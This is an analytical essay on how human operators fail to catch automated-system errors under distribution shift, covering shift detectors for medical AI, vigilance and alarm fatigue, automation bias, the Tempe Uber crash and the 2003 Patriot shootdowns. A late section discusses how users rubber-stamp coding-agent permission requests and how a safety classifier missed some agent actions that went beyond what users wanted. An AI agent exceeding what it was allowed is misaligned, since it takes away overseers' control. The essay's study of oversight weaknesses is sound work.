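If people are poor at recognising unfamiliar cases, software could do it for them. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, first measured how badly three health models did on data from other sources. Accuracy fell from 92 to 74 percent for a model for skin lesions, from 82 to 27 percent for one that recognised Parkinson's disease from movement, and from 79 to 2 percent for one that classified lung sounds, when it was given recordings from a particular electronic stethoscope. The models also classified meaningless inputs. For example, the skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion.

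Park and colleagues then tried three detectors that work with an existing model and do not require anyone to retrain it.

The first uses the numbers that a neural network calculates inside its layers while it processes an image. For each answer the model knows, such as "bleeding", the detector records the average of these numbers over the training images and how they vary together. It then measures how far a new image is from each average:

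distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of numbers for the new image, μ is the average list for one answer, and Σ describes how the numbers vary. A deviation counts for more if the number hardly varied in training. If the new image is far from every average, the detector flags it. The second detector checks whether the network's internal patterns occur together in combinations that stay within the limits seen in training.

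The third detector uses the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. Suppose the CT tool gives a scan a score of 10 for "no bleeding" and 6 for "bleeding", which works out to a 98 percent probability of "no bleeding". A second scan with scores of 3 and −1 also gets 98 percent, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The detector treats the second scan as less familiar because its scores are lower overall.

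Each detector needs a cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar cases. For two of them, Park and colleagues describe setting it so that 95 percent of familiar cases are classed as familiar, which means the other 5 percent trigger false alarms. In most of their tests, the detectors were more than 95 percent accurate at telling familiar from unfamiliar data.

That sounds better than it would be in practice. Suppose 1 percent of head scans are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 percent of them, with false alarms on 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 scans:

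- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them
- 95 of the 590 warnings are real, or about 16 percent

In the rural department, this would mean about 172 warnings a year, 28 of them real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half of the warnings to be real, with 95 percent of unfamiliar scans still caught. About one in 1,900 scans without a warning would be unfamiliar.

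A real warning also doesn't mean that the tool's answer is wrong. Suppose the CT tool were as accurate as the skin model, which was right on 92 percent of familiar cases and 74 percent of unfamiliar ones. About 64 of the 590 scans with a warning, or 11 percent, would then have a wrong answer, compared with 8 percent of the scans without one. The warning would hardly help the doctor find errors. It would help more if accuracy fell much further on unfamiliar scans, as it did for the lung sounds, or if the familiar scans that set off the warning were harder for the tool than average, which is plausible.

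Because the rural department's scanner is old, the detector may flag nearly every scan there if the company sets the cut-off with scans from the city. The hospital would learn from these warnings that its scanner is unlike those in the training data, but they would not help the doctor choose between patients. The company could reset the cut-off with rural scans, and the detector would then flag only scans that are unusual for the department. But it would also stop warning about the scanner, even if the tool still read those images badly, so the hospital would need the local accuracy test to find that out.

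### What operators do with warnings

Warnings about individual cases have an advantage over general accuracy figures. Slides from the Origen workshop summarise earlier experiments in which an accuracy figure changed how much people relied on a system overall but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whereas information about the system's uncertainty in each case did. However, Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores and training as inconsistent.

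In a user study, Park and colleagues converted the detector's result into a confidence score and showed it to people alongside the model's diagnosis. The score helped participants trust only high-scoring results when making a medical decision and disregard the rest. Participants also found the models more trustworthy when they could see the score. But the study does not show that people can deal with a detector's mistakes. Someone who simply follows the score will disregard a good result after a false alarm and accept a bad one when the detector misses an unfamiliar case.

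*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) includes a study of radiologists using an AI with alerts for unusually high or low confidence. The alerts had no significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists' first answers were right on average, so there was little for the alerts to improve. The radiologists also showed no clear preference for the version with alerts, although radiologists in an earlier part of the research had liked the idea. Very high or very low confidence figures triggered the alerts, so they may have added little to what the radiologists could already see.

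These two studies may be compatible. People who use a health app at home usually can't judge a skin lesion themselves, so a score gives them information they lack, whereas a radiologist can look at the image. The rural doctor is somewhere in between. If this explanation is right, a warning should help her most with the scans she finds hard to read.

A warning can also be easy to understand without improving the operator's work. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people supervise a model that labelled pictures of animals as cats or dogs. Participants saw 15 pictures at a time and had 18 seconds to correct any mistakes. Each set contained five errors, all marked with a yellow border to show low confidence. The errors were mislabelled cats and dogs for some participants and, for the others, animals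 the model had never learned to classify, such as squirrels.

The group that saw the unfamiliar animals rated the model as easier to understand and corrected its errors faster, but corrected fewer of them. Harris and colleagues had expected this group to do better, because it is obvious why a model would be unsure about a squirrel. The result is hard to interpret because the two groups saw different pictures, and some of the small mammals may have been difficult to recognise quickly. Still, people missed errors even though the border marked every one.

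Gaube and colleagues note that people may also miss a cue because the interface presents it badly or shows it too briefly. For the CT tool, a warning that reads "unfamiliar image: slices thicker than in the training data" would be more useful than a yellow border, because the doctor could check the reason and know to look for small bleeds. However, the detectors that Park and colleagues tested produce a score, so somebody would have to work out the reason separately. If most warnings turn out to be false, the doctor may also stop reading them, partly because of limited attention and a heavy workload.

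### Deciding in advance which cases the system may handle

People can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding before the system runs which kinds of case to leave to it. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. They tested it on online comment moderation, where there are far too many comments for a person to check each one. Participants searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at how an AI model had classified the results, and decided whether the model was reliable on comments with that word. If so, they made the word a rule. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words and the model classified it as toxic.

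The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. A rule can raise precision while reducing coverage. Suppose a model reports 100 comments, 60 of them toxic. A set of rules might keep only 50 of those reports, of which 42 are toxic. Precision rises from 60 to 84 percent, but the system no longer reports the other 18 toxic comments.

Lai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 240 online workers. Some used a model trained on the same kind of comments, and others used one trained on different data. In both groups, the workers' rules made the model more precise than it was alone. Compared with simply reporting every comment that contained a chosen word, combining the rules with the model did better when the model was trained on the same kind of comments and worse when it was not. The workers could therefore find areas where the unsuitable model was more reliable,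 but not reliable enough to make it worth using.

If the rural department's CT tool does badly on scans from the old machine, excluding children and patients with implants may improve its results without making them good enough.

Another approach divides the work between the AI and people according to the AI's confidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied fact-checking and concluded that the best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives the rest to people, along with its prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. But if a distribution shift makes the AI confidently wrong about a case, that case will never reach a person. A rule based on the input, such as a patient's age, does not have this weakness, but it works only for differences that somebody has thought of.

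Research on radiologists also supports dividing the cases. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. If a blurred patch looks like blood to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

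This can be reconciled with the nurse study, in which misleading predictions had a strong influence, if people give an AI about the same weight in every case. They would then give it too little weight when it is right and too much when it is wrong. Giving it a constant weight would also be consistent with the similar corrections that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues observed.

Lai and colleagues intend their method for large numbers of fairly low-stakes decisions, and accept that people should make the final decision in every high-stakes case. The rural department has only eight scans a day, so letting the tool decide alone would save little work, and a missed bleed could kill a patient. The department could still use the same kind of rule to decide which scans need a second reading. For example, it could send every scan of a child or a patient with an implant to the city, whatever the tool's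 answer. The doctor would then not have to judge at three in the morning whether one of those scans was unusual enough to justify the call.

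## Keeping attention through long shifts and heavy workloads

A rule that sends every child's scan to the city works no matter how tired the doctor is. Where no rule applies, someone has to keep watching for the unexpected. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argued that automation leaves people the part of the job they do worst. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and an operator who no longer does the work loses the skill she needs to take over. An alarm could alert her to a problem, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm stopped working.

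Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's experiments to make its argument. Those experiments and later ones suggest four separate reasons an operator may miss a mismatch. The operator may have been watching for too long. The operator may have other work to do and a system that has rarely failed. Unfamiliar cases may be so rare that the operator stops searching too soon, or so many warnings may have been false that the operator no longer acts on them.

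With only eight scans a day, the rural doctor never has to monitor the CT tool for long. If her hospital joined a regional reading centre, one radiologist there would supervise the tool for many small hospitals through an eight-hour shift.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand jumped two seconds instead of one about 12 times every half-hour, and the watcher had to press a button when it did. Detection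 fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then more slowly.

This fall in the detection of rare signals is called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. If scan reading followed the same pattern, the radiologist would spend almost her entire shift at the lower level of detection.

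Researchers still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, traces the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal (a higher threshold, in signal detection terms) and Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from other events (a lower sensitivity). Jerison and Pickett suggested that people might simply stop looking for a while. Someone who looks away reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a higher threshold combined with a lower sensitivity. At the reading centre, reminding the radiologist what an unfamiliar scan looks like might help if her threshold has risen, but it would do nothing if she has stopped looking.

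People also detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if signals are equally common among those events. A radiologist with 480 scans to read might therefore miss a larger share of the unfamiliar ones than a colleague with 120, even apart from the effect of having less time for each.

However, a CT scan is much more interesting than a clock hand, and attention may hold up better on complex displays. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes, people monitored complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals. Their performance fell little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. A trial in British breast screening, where two people read each mammogram, casts further doubt on the clock task as a model. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different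 Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, had the second reader go through some batches in the opposite order. This should help if readers tire towards the end of a batch, because the scans one reader saw last would be the first the other saw. Among almost 1.2 million women, it made no difference to how many cancers the readers found. These readers could take breaks and expected to find a cancer now and then, so the result may not apply to someone who checks a tool's answers under time pressure.

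### Reliable systems and competing work

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to steer, manage the fuel and monitor the engine gauges. An automated system also monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

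After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the faults with either kind of system, so boredom cannot explain the result. People had checked the part of the job that seemed safe less often so they could attend to the parts that needed attention.

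Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that a missed fault does not prove that someone checked too seldom. A person with three tasks can't watch all of them continuously, and should look least often at the one that goes wrong least often. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to compare how often people look with how often an ideal monitor would. This is a good objection, but it doesn't remove the risk after a distribution shift, because a radiologist will go on checking a CT tool at the rate that was sensible before.

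### Rare cases

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. They missed 16 percent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found a tool stopped searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

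Some of these misses were slips. Most of the effect disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. But the effect also appeared among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer.

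Part of this is again reasonable, since a lower share of targets justifies a higher threshold. The problem is probably worse for unfamiliar scans, because they can be odd in many ways, whereas Wolfe's volunteers and the radiologists knew what a tool or a tumour looks like.

### Warnings that are usually false

A detector that warns of unfamiliar scans would make the search easier, but only if the radiologist acts on its warnings. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are true will miss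 about three-quarters of the real problems.

Hospitals already have too many alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors of 77 intensive care beds in 31 days, though many were silent messages on a screen. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 89 percent were false.

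In the previous section's example, only 16 percent of a detector's warnings were real. With 480 scans a shift, the radiologist would get about 28 warnings, four or five of them real. If she responded to a random 16 percent of the warnings, she would catch fewer than one unfamiliar scan per shift. This estimate is pessimistic because she can glance at a scan before deciding whether to take the warning seriously, and the students had no such evidence.

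### What a heavier workload costs

A radiologist who works eight hours without a break has four minutes per scan if she reads 120 scans, and one minute if she reads 480. If 1 percent of scans are unfamiliar, she will see on average 1.2 of them in the lighter shift and 4.8 in the heavier one. The table shows how many of these she will miss.

| Scans per shift | Time for each | Unfamiliar scans | Missed at a 10 percent miss rate | Missed at a 30 percent miss rate |
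|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 minutes | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 480 | 1 minute | 4.8 | 0.48 | 1.44 |

In the heavier shift, a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 30 percent means about one more missed scan a day. The two effects multiply, so if the centre quadruples the workload and the miss rate triples as a result, it will miss twelve times as many unfamiliar scans.

The miss rates are assumptions. They are close to the 12 and 30 percent in the mammogram study, but the difference there came from how rare cancer was. Nobody has measured how the miss rate for unfamiliar scans depends on workload. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on warnings. If the radiologist spent five minutes on each of 28 warnings, she would have about 45 seconds for each of the other scans.

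### Errors that come with the system's help

These causes help explain how an operator can overlook a problem. Studies of automation bias measure how often operators adopt a system's wrong answer, which is slightly different. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on legal liability for failed oversight, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 45.5 percent of the errors that clinicians made with AI help came from automation bias.

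Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. They read every scan once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence figure, two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87 to 96 percent with the system's help, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings. Wang and colleagues counted 132 of these errors as automation bias, because the clinician had been right alone but was wrong when the system gave a wrong diagnosis.

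The 45.5 percent is a share of a small number. Without the system, the clinicians had made about 1,020 errors, so it removed far more errors than it added. Some of the count also reflects that people don't always give the same answer to the same scan. On scans where the system was wrong, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one in about 64 readings, and they can't have got those right answers from the system.

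A fairer measure is their total accuracy on the scans the system got wrong, which fell from about 77 to 67 percent. On the scans it got right, their accuracy rose from 88 to 99 percent. If both effects stayed the same after a distribution shift, the system would have to be wrong on more than half of scans for its help to do more harm than good. This is much less alarming than the result of the experiment with nursing students.

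Wang and colleagues gave their clinicians favourable conditions by showing them examples of the system's errors and telling them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. Clinicians still followed wrong answers that the system gave with low confidence, and those with less relevant experience were more easily misled. In interviews afterwards, all the clinicians denied that the system had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its doctors whether a system misleads them.

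Other experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. A good product could become this inaccurate in a hospital where conditions differ from those it was trained for, and by then its users would have had far more than ten correct suggestions to build their trust.

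Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, gave 44 AI-trained doctors advice from a language model. Those who got only correct advice reached 84.9 percent diagnostic accuracy, and those who got some wrong advice reached 73.3 percent. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

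### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

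The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A human operator is there to catch such failures, and any driver who was watching would have recognised a person with a bicycle. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

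A few months earlier, Uber had also removed the second person from each test car, who had handled records and other tasks that distract a driver. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions. A camera filmed the safety drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, so nobody enforced the company's ban on phones.

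The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's drug use and her crossing outside a crosswalk, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

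Uber knew that its drivers had long, uneventful shifts in a car that mostly drove well, yet it had each of them work alone. A hospital that buys the CT tool and then cancels the second reading at night would be doing something similar. The crash is not a clean example of a vigilance decrement, though, because watching a television show is a choice.

### Approving what coding agents do

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Many ask the user for permission before taking a step that could do damage. The user then acts as an operator and may see dozens of these requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless.

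Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether people read the requests before approving them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do harm. A careful user rejects those 20 and another 50 that she considers unnecessary. A careless user rejects 70 at random and stops only one or two of the harmful ones. Both users approve 93 percent, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, for instance because a tester planted them.

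Users reject only one request in 14, and truly dangerous requests are presumably much rarer. Users therefore see few real dangers among many false alarms, which is good reason to suspect that they stop reading the requests, though the approval rate can't confirm it.

Many users eventually let the agent act without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving every step. They might also give the agent harder jobs that need more correction. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users catch.

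To reduce the number of permission requests, Anthropic confined its agent to certain files and network connections, within which it may act freely. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84 percent fewer requests in the company's own use. Anthropic later added a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In the company's own test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The 93 percent approval rate does not show how many such actions people miss. These are also Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. Still, a limit on what the agent can reach works even when nobody is paying attention.

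### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Organisations choosing a remedy will find more advice than evidence. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews generally recommend remedies without bringing together tests of whether they work. One of the most common remedies, telling people to pay attention, has been failing since Mackworth's early experiments, in which urging participants to be especially attentive made no difference.

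*The vigilance decrement* reports that a half-hour break or even a telephone call helped Mackworth's participants. In an experiment by Jenkins in 1958, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Breaks are easy to provide, and the laboratory evidence for them is strong, though the breast-screening trial suggests that the benefit may be smaller for people who read real scans. A break leaves the radiologist fresher, but it doesn't make unfamiliar scans more common or reduce false alarms.

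**Rotation.** Two radiologists could swap every half-hour between supervising the tool and other work, which would give each a change without costing the centre any time. There is better evidence for briefly handing the automated task back to people. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulator again and had people monitor the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures. Radiologists could likewise read some scans each day without the tool, which would also maintain the skill that Bainbridge worried about.

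Managers can make problems less rare by planting scans with known problems in the normal work and telling the radiologist straight away whether she caught them. They can also use these scans to test her. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people through the following stretch, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. False alarms also increase, because people mainly become readier to report something. If the centre planted 24 unfamiliar scans among 480 real ones, unfamiliar scans would rise from 1 to nearly 6 percent of the total, and the shift's work would take about 24 minutes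 longer. However, practice with planted cases such as metal implants may not prepare the radiologist for a fault that nobody has imagined.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forced checks, which made some participants decide before they saw an AI system's advice and others wait for it or ask for it. All these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants also tended to like the more effective designs less, so users might find ways around them. Forced checks also take time. An extra 30 seconds per scan takes up four hours of an eight-hour shift with 480 scans, but only one hour with 120. An organisation that wants its operators to check properly therefore has to limit their workload first.

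**Withheld answers.** Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the system's answer when it was more likely to mislead the person than to correct them, which was mostly in the middle range of its output. They calculated that this would have reduced errors from automation bias by 42 percent but total errors by only 9 percent, from 290 to 265. They chose the range using the same readings they tested it on, so the real benefit may be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation from 2026, found that hiding answers helped when the person was better than the AI, but that showing every answer was preferable when the AI was better. A distribution shift can make the AI worse than the person without anyone noticing. It can also make the AI confidently wrong, so that the most misleading answers no longer fall in the middle range.

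**Job design.** Sterz and colleagues require an operator to want to reduce the risk, and a tedious job can wear down that motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking student tests to oversee an AI system doing the marking. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began re-marking every answer themselves, but they could not finish and found the task frustrating. Some reported feeling useless, bored or tired. One participant who concentrated on students about to fail because of an AI error found the work more satisfying.

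The participants then designed their own screens. Two groups left out the button for accepting individual marks because it drew them into judging every answer, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another group wanted a "Board of Shame" where markers could share strange answers. They meant it as fun, but a reading centre could use such a board to log unfamiliar cases, and might get more entries than from a form. One participant wanted to begin with the marks about which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". With the CT tool, that order would leave the scans it gets wrong with high confidence until the end of the shift.

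Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors, and their workshop had only 12 volunteers. Their study is better evidence about why operators dislike the job than about how to improve it. But the first complaint, that participants did not know exactly what they were responsible for, would be easy to act on. The radiologist at the reading centre, for example, needs to know whether she should read all 480 scans herself or find the five that the tool should never have handled.

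## Deciding to stop or override when time is short

An operator who suspects a mismatch is seldom certain of it and may have to act before she can find out. The rural doctor can accept the CT tool's answer, or ignore it and read the scan herself. The better choice depends on how often she and the tool are each wrong, and on how likely it is that the scan differs from the training data.

### How much suspicion is enough

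Suppose the tool errs on 10 percent of familiar scans and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones, while the doctor errs on 16 percent of either kind when she reads alone. If p is the probability that a scan is unfamiliar, the tool's expected error rate is:

0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.40 × p = 0.10 + 0.30p

If all errors are equally bad, she should switch to manual reading when this exceeds 0.16, which means when p is above 20 percent. She can therefore be right to switch even when she thinks the scan is probably an ordinary one. The general form is:

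threshold for p = (operator's error rate − system's error rate on familiar cases) ÷ (system's error rate on unfamiliar cases − system's error rate on familiar cases)

The doctor has to estimate p from the cues she has. In the earlier example of an automatic detector, about 16 percent of the warnings were real, so with a warning alone, p would be just below the threshold. Suppose she also notices streaks that are three times as common in unfamiliar scans as in familiar ones. If the streaks are independent of whatever set off the warning, p rises to about 37 percent, and she should read the scan herself.

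Some errors are worse than others, so the next table splits the same error rates into missed bleeds and false alarms for 1,000 scans, 20 of which show bleeding.

| Reader | Missed bleeds | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, familiar scans | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Tool, unfamiliar scans | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Doctor alone | 3 | 157 | 160 |

If a missed bleed counts as much as 100 false alarms, the weighted error totals are 298, 1,588 and 457, and the threshold falls from 20 to about 12 percent. But if the doctor missed six bleeds and raised 154 false alarms, her weighted total would be 754 and the threshold would rise to about 35 percent, although she would still make 160 errors. Whether the seriousness of a missed bleed is a reason to switch to manual reading therefore depends on how many bleeds the doctor herself misses.

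Delay also changes the threshold. If the extra minutes of manual reading do as much harm as three more errors per 100 scans, the threshold rises from 20 to 30 percent. If instead hurrying raises the doctor's own error rate from 16 to 25 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A more accurate reader can lower the threshold, even if the doctor has to wait for her. Suppose a radiologist in the city errs on 4 percent of scans, and waiting for her does as much harm as nine more errors per 100 scans. The doctor should then send her the scan whenever p is above 10 percent.

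### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Engineers programmed its rules for recognising threats, whereas the CT tool learned from data. But conditions in Iraq in 2003 differed from those Patriot's designers and crews had prepared for, and the system shot down two friendly aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces part of the problem to the 1970s. He is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of the human causes afterwards. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting off a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly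 aircraft to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success made the Army complacent.

The first shootdown happened early on 23 March 2003, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. As the second jet began to descend, a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.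 Their missile killed both airmen in the second jet.

The British inquiry found many contributing factors:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
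- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not false alarms. US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

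The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened despite a precaution against another mistake. Hawley writes that commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the target point, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the ballistic missile. There was no missile, but a US Navy F/A-18 was flying nearby, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot.

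The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the war was a poor match for Patriot's design. Crews used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days they engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. This resembles a prevalence shift. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), there would be about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile tracks would be false. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one in 200 would be false. A crew trained for that heavier attack would trust the missile symbol far too much in the war that took place.

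Even so, if the only choices were to fire or hold fire, the crew that shot down the Tornado was not obviously unreasonable to fire. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and when holding fire may mean death, even a modest chance that the missile is real can justify a shot. Their mistake is clearer when we consider that they could have used more of the minute before deciding, since a few more seconds might have shown that the track was an aircraft.

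Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the trust in automation. The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage. It recommended giving operators more control without abandoning automation.

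### Does the Navy's approach work better?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot missile defence system with Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships. Both can identify and fire at threats without human input. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred human decisions, and several qualified sailors helped to identify a track even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might fail.

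The contrast weakens when time is short. The same manual tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact, but if time is short and they receive no correct IFF reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew treated the Tornado in much the same way.

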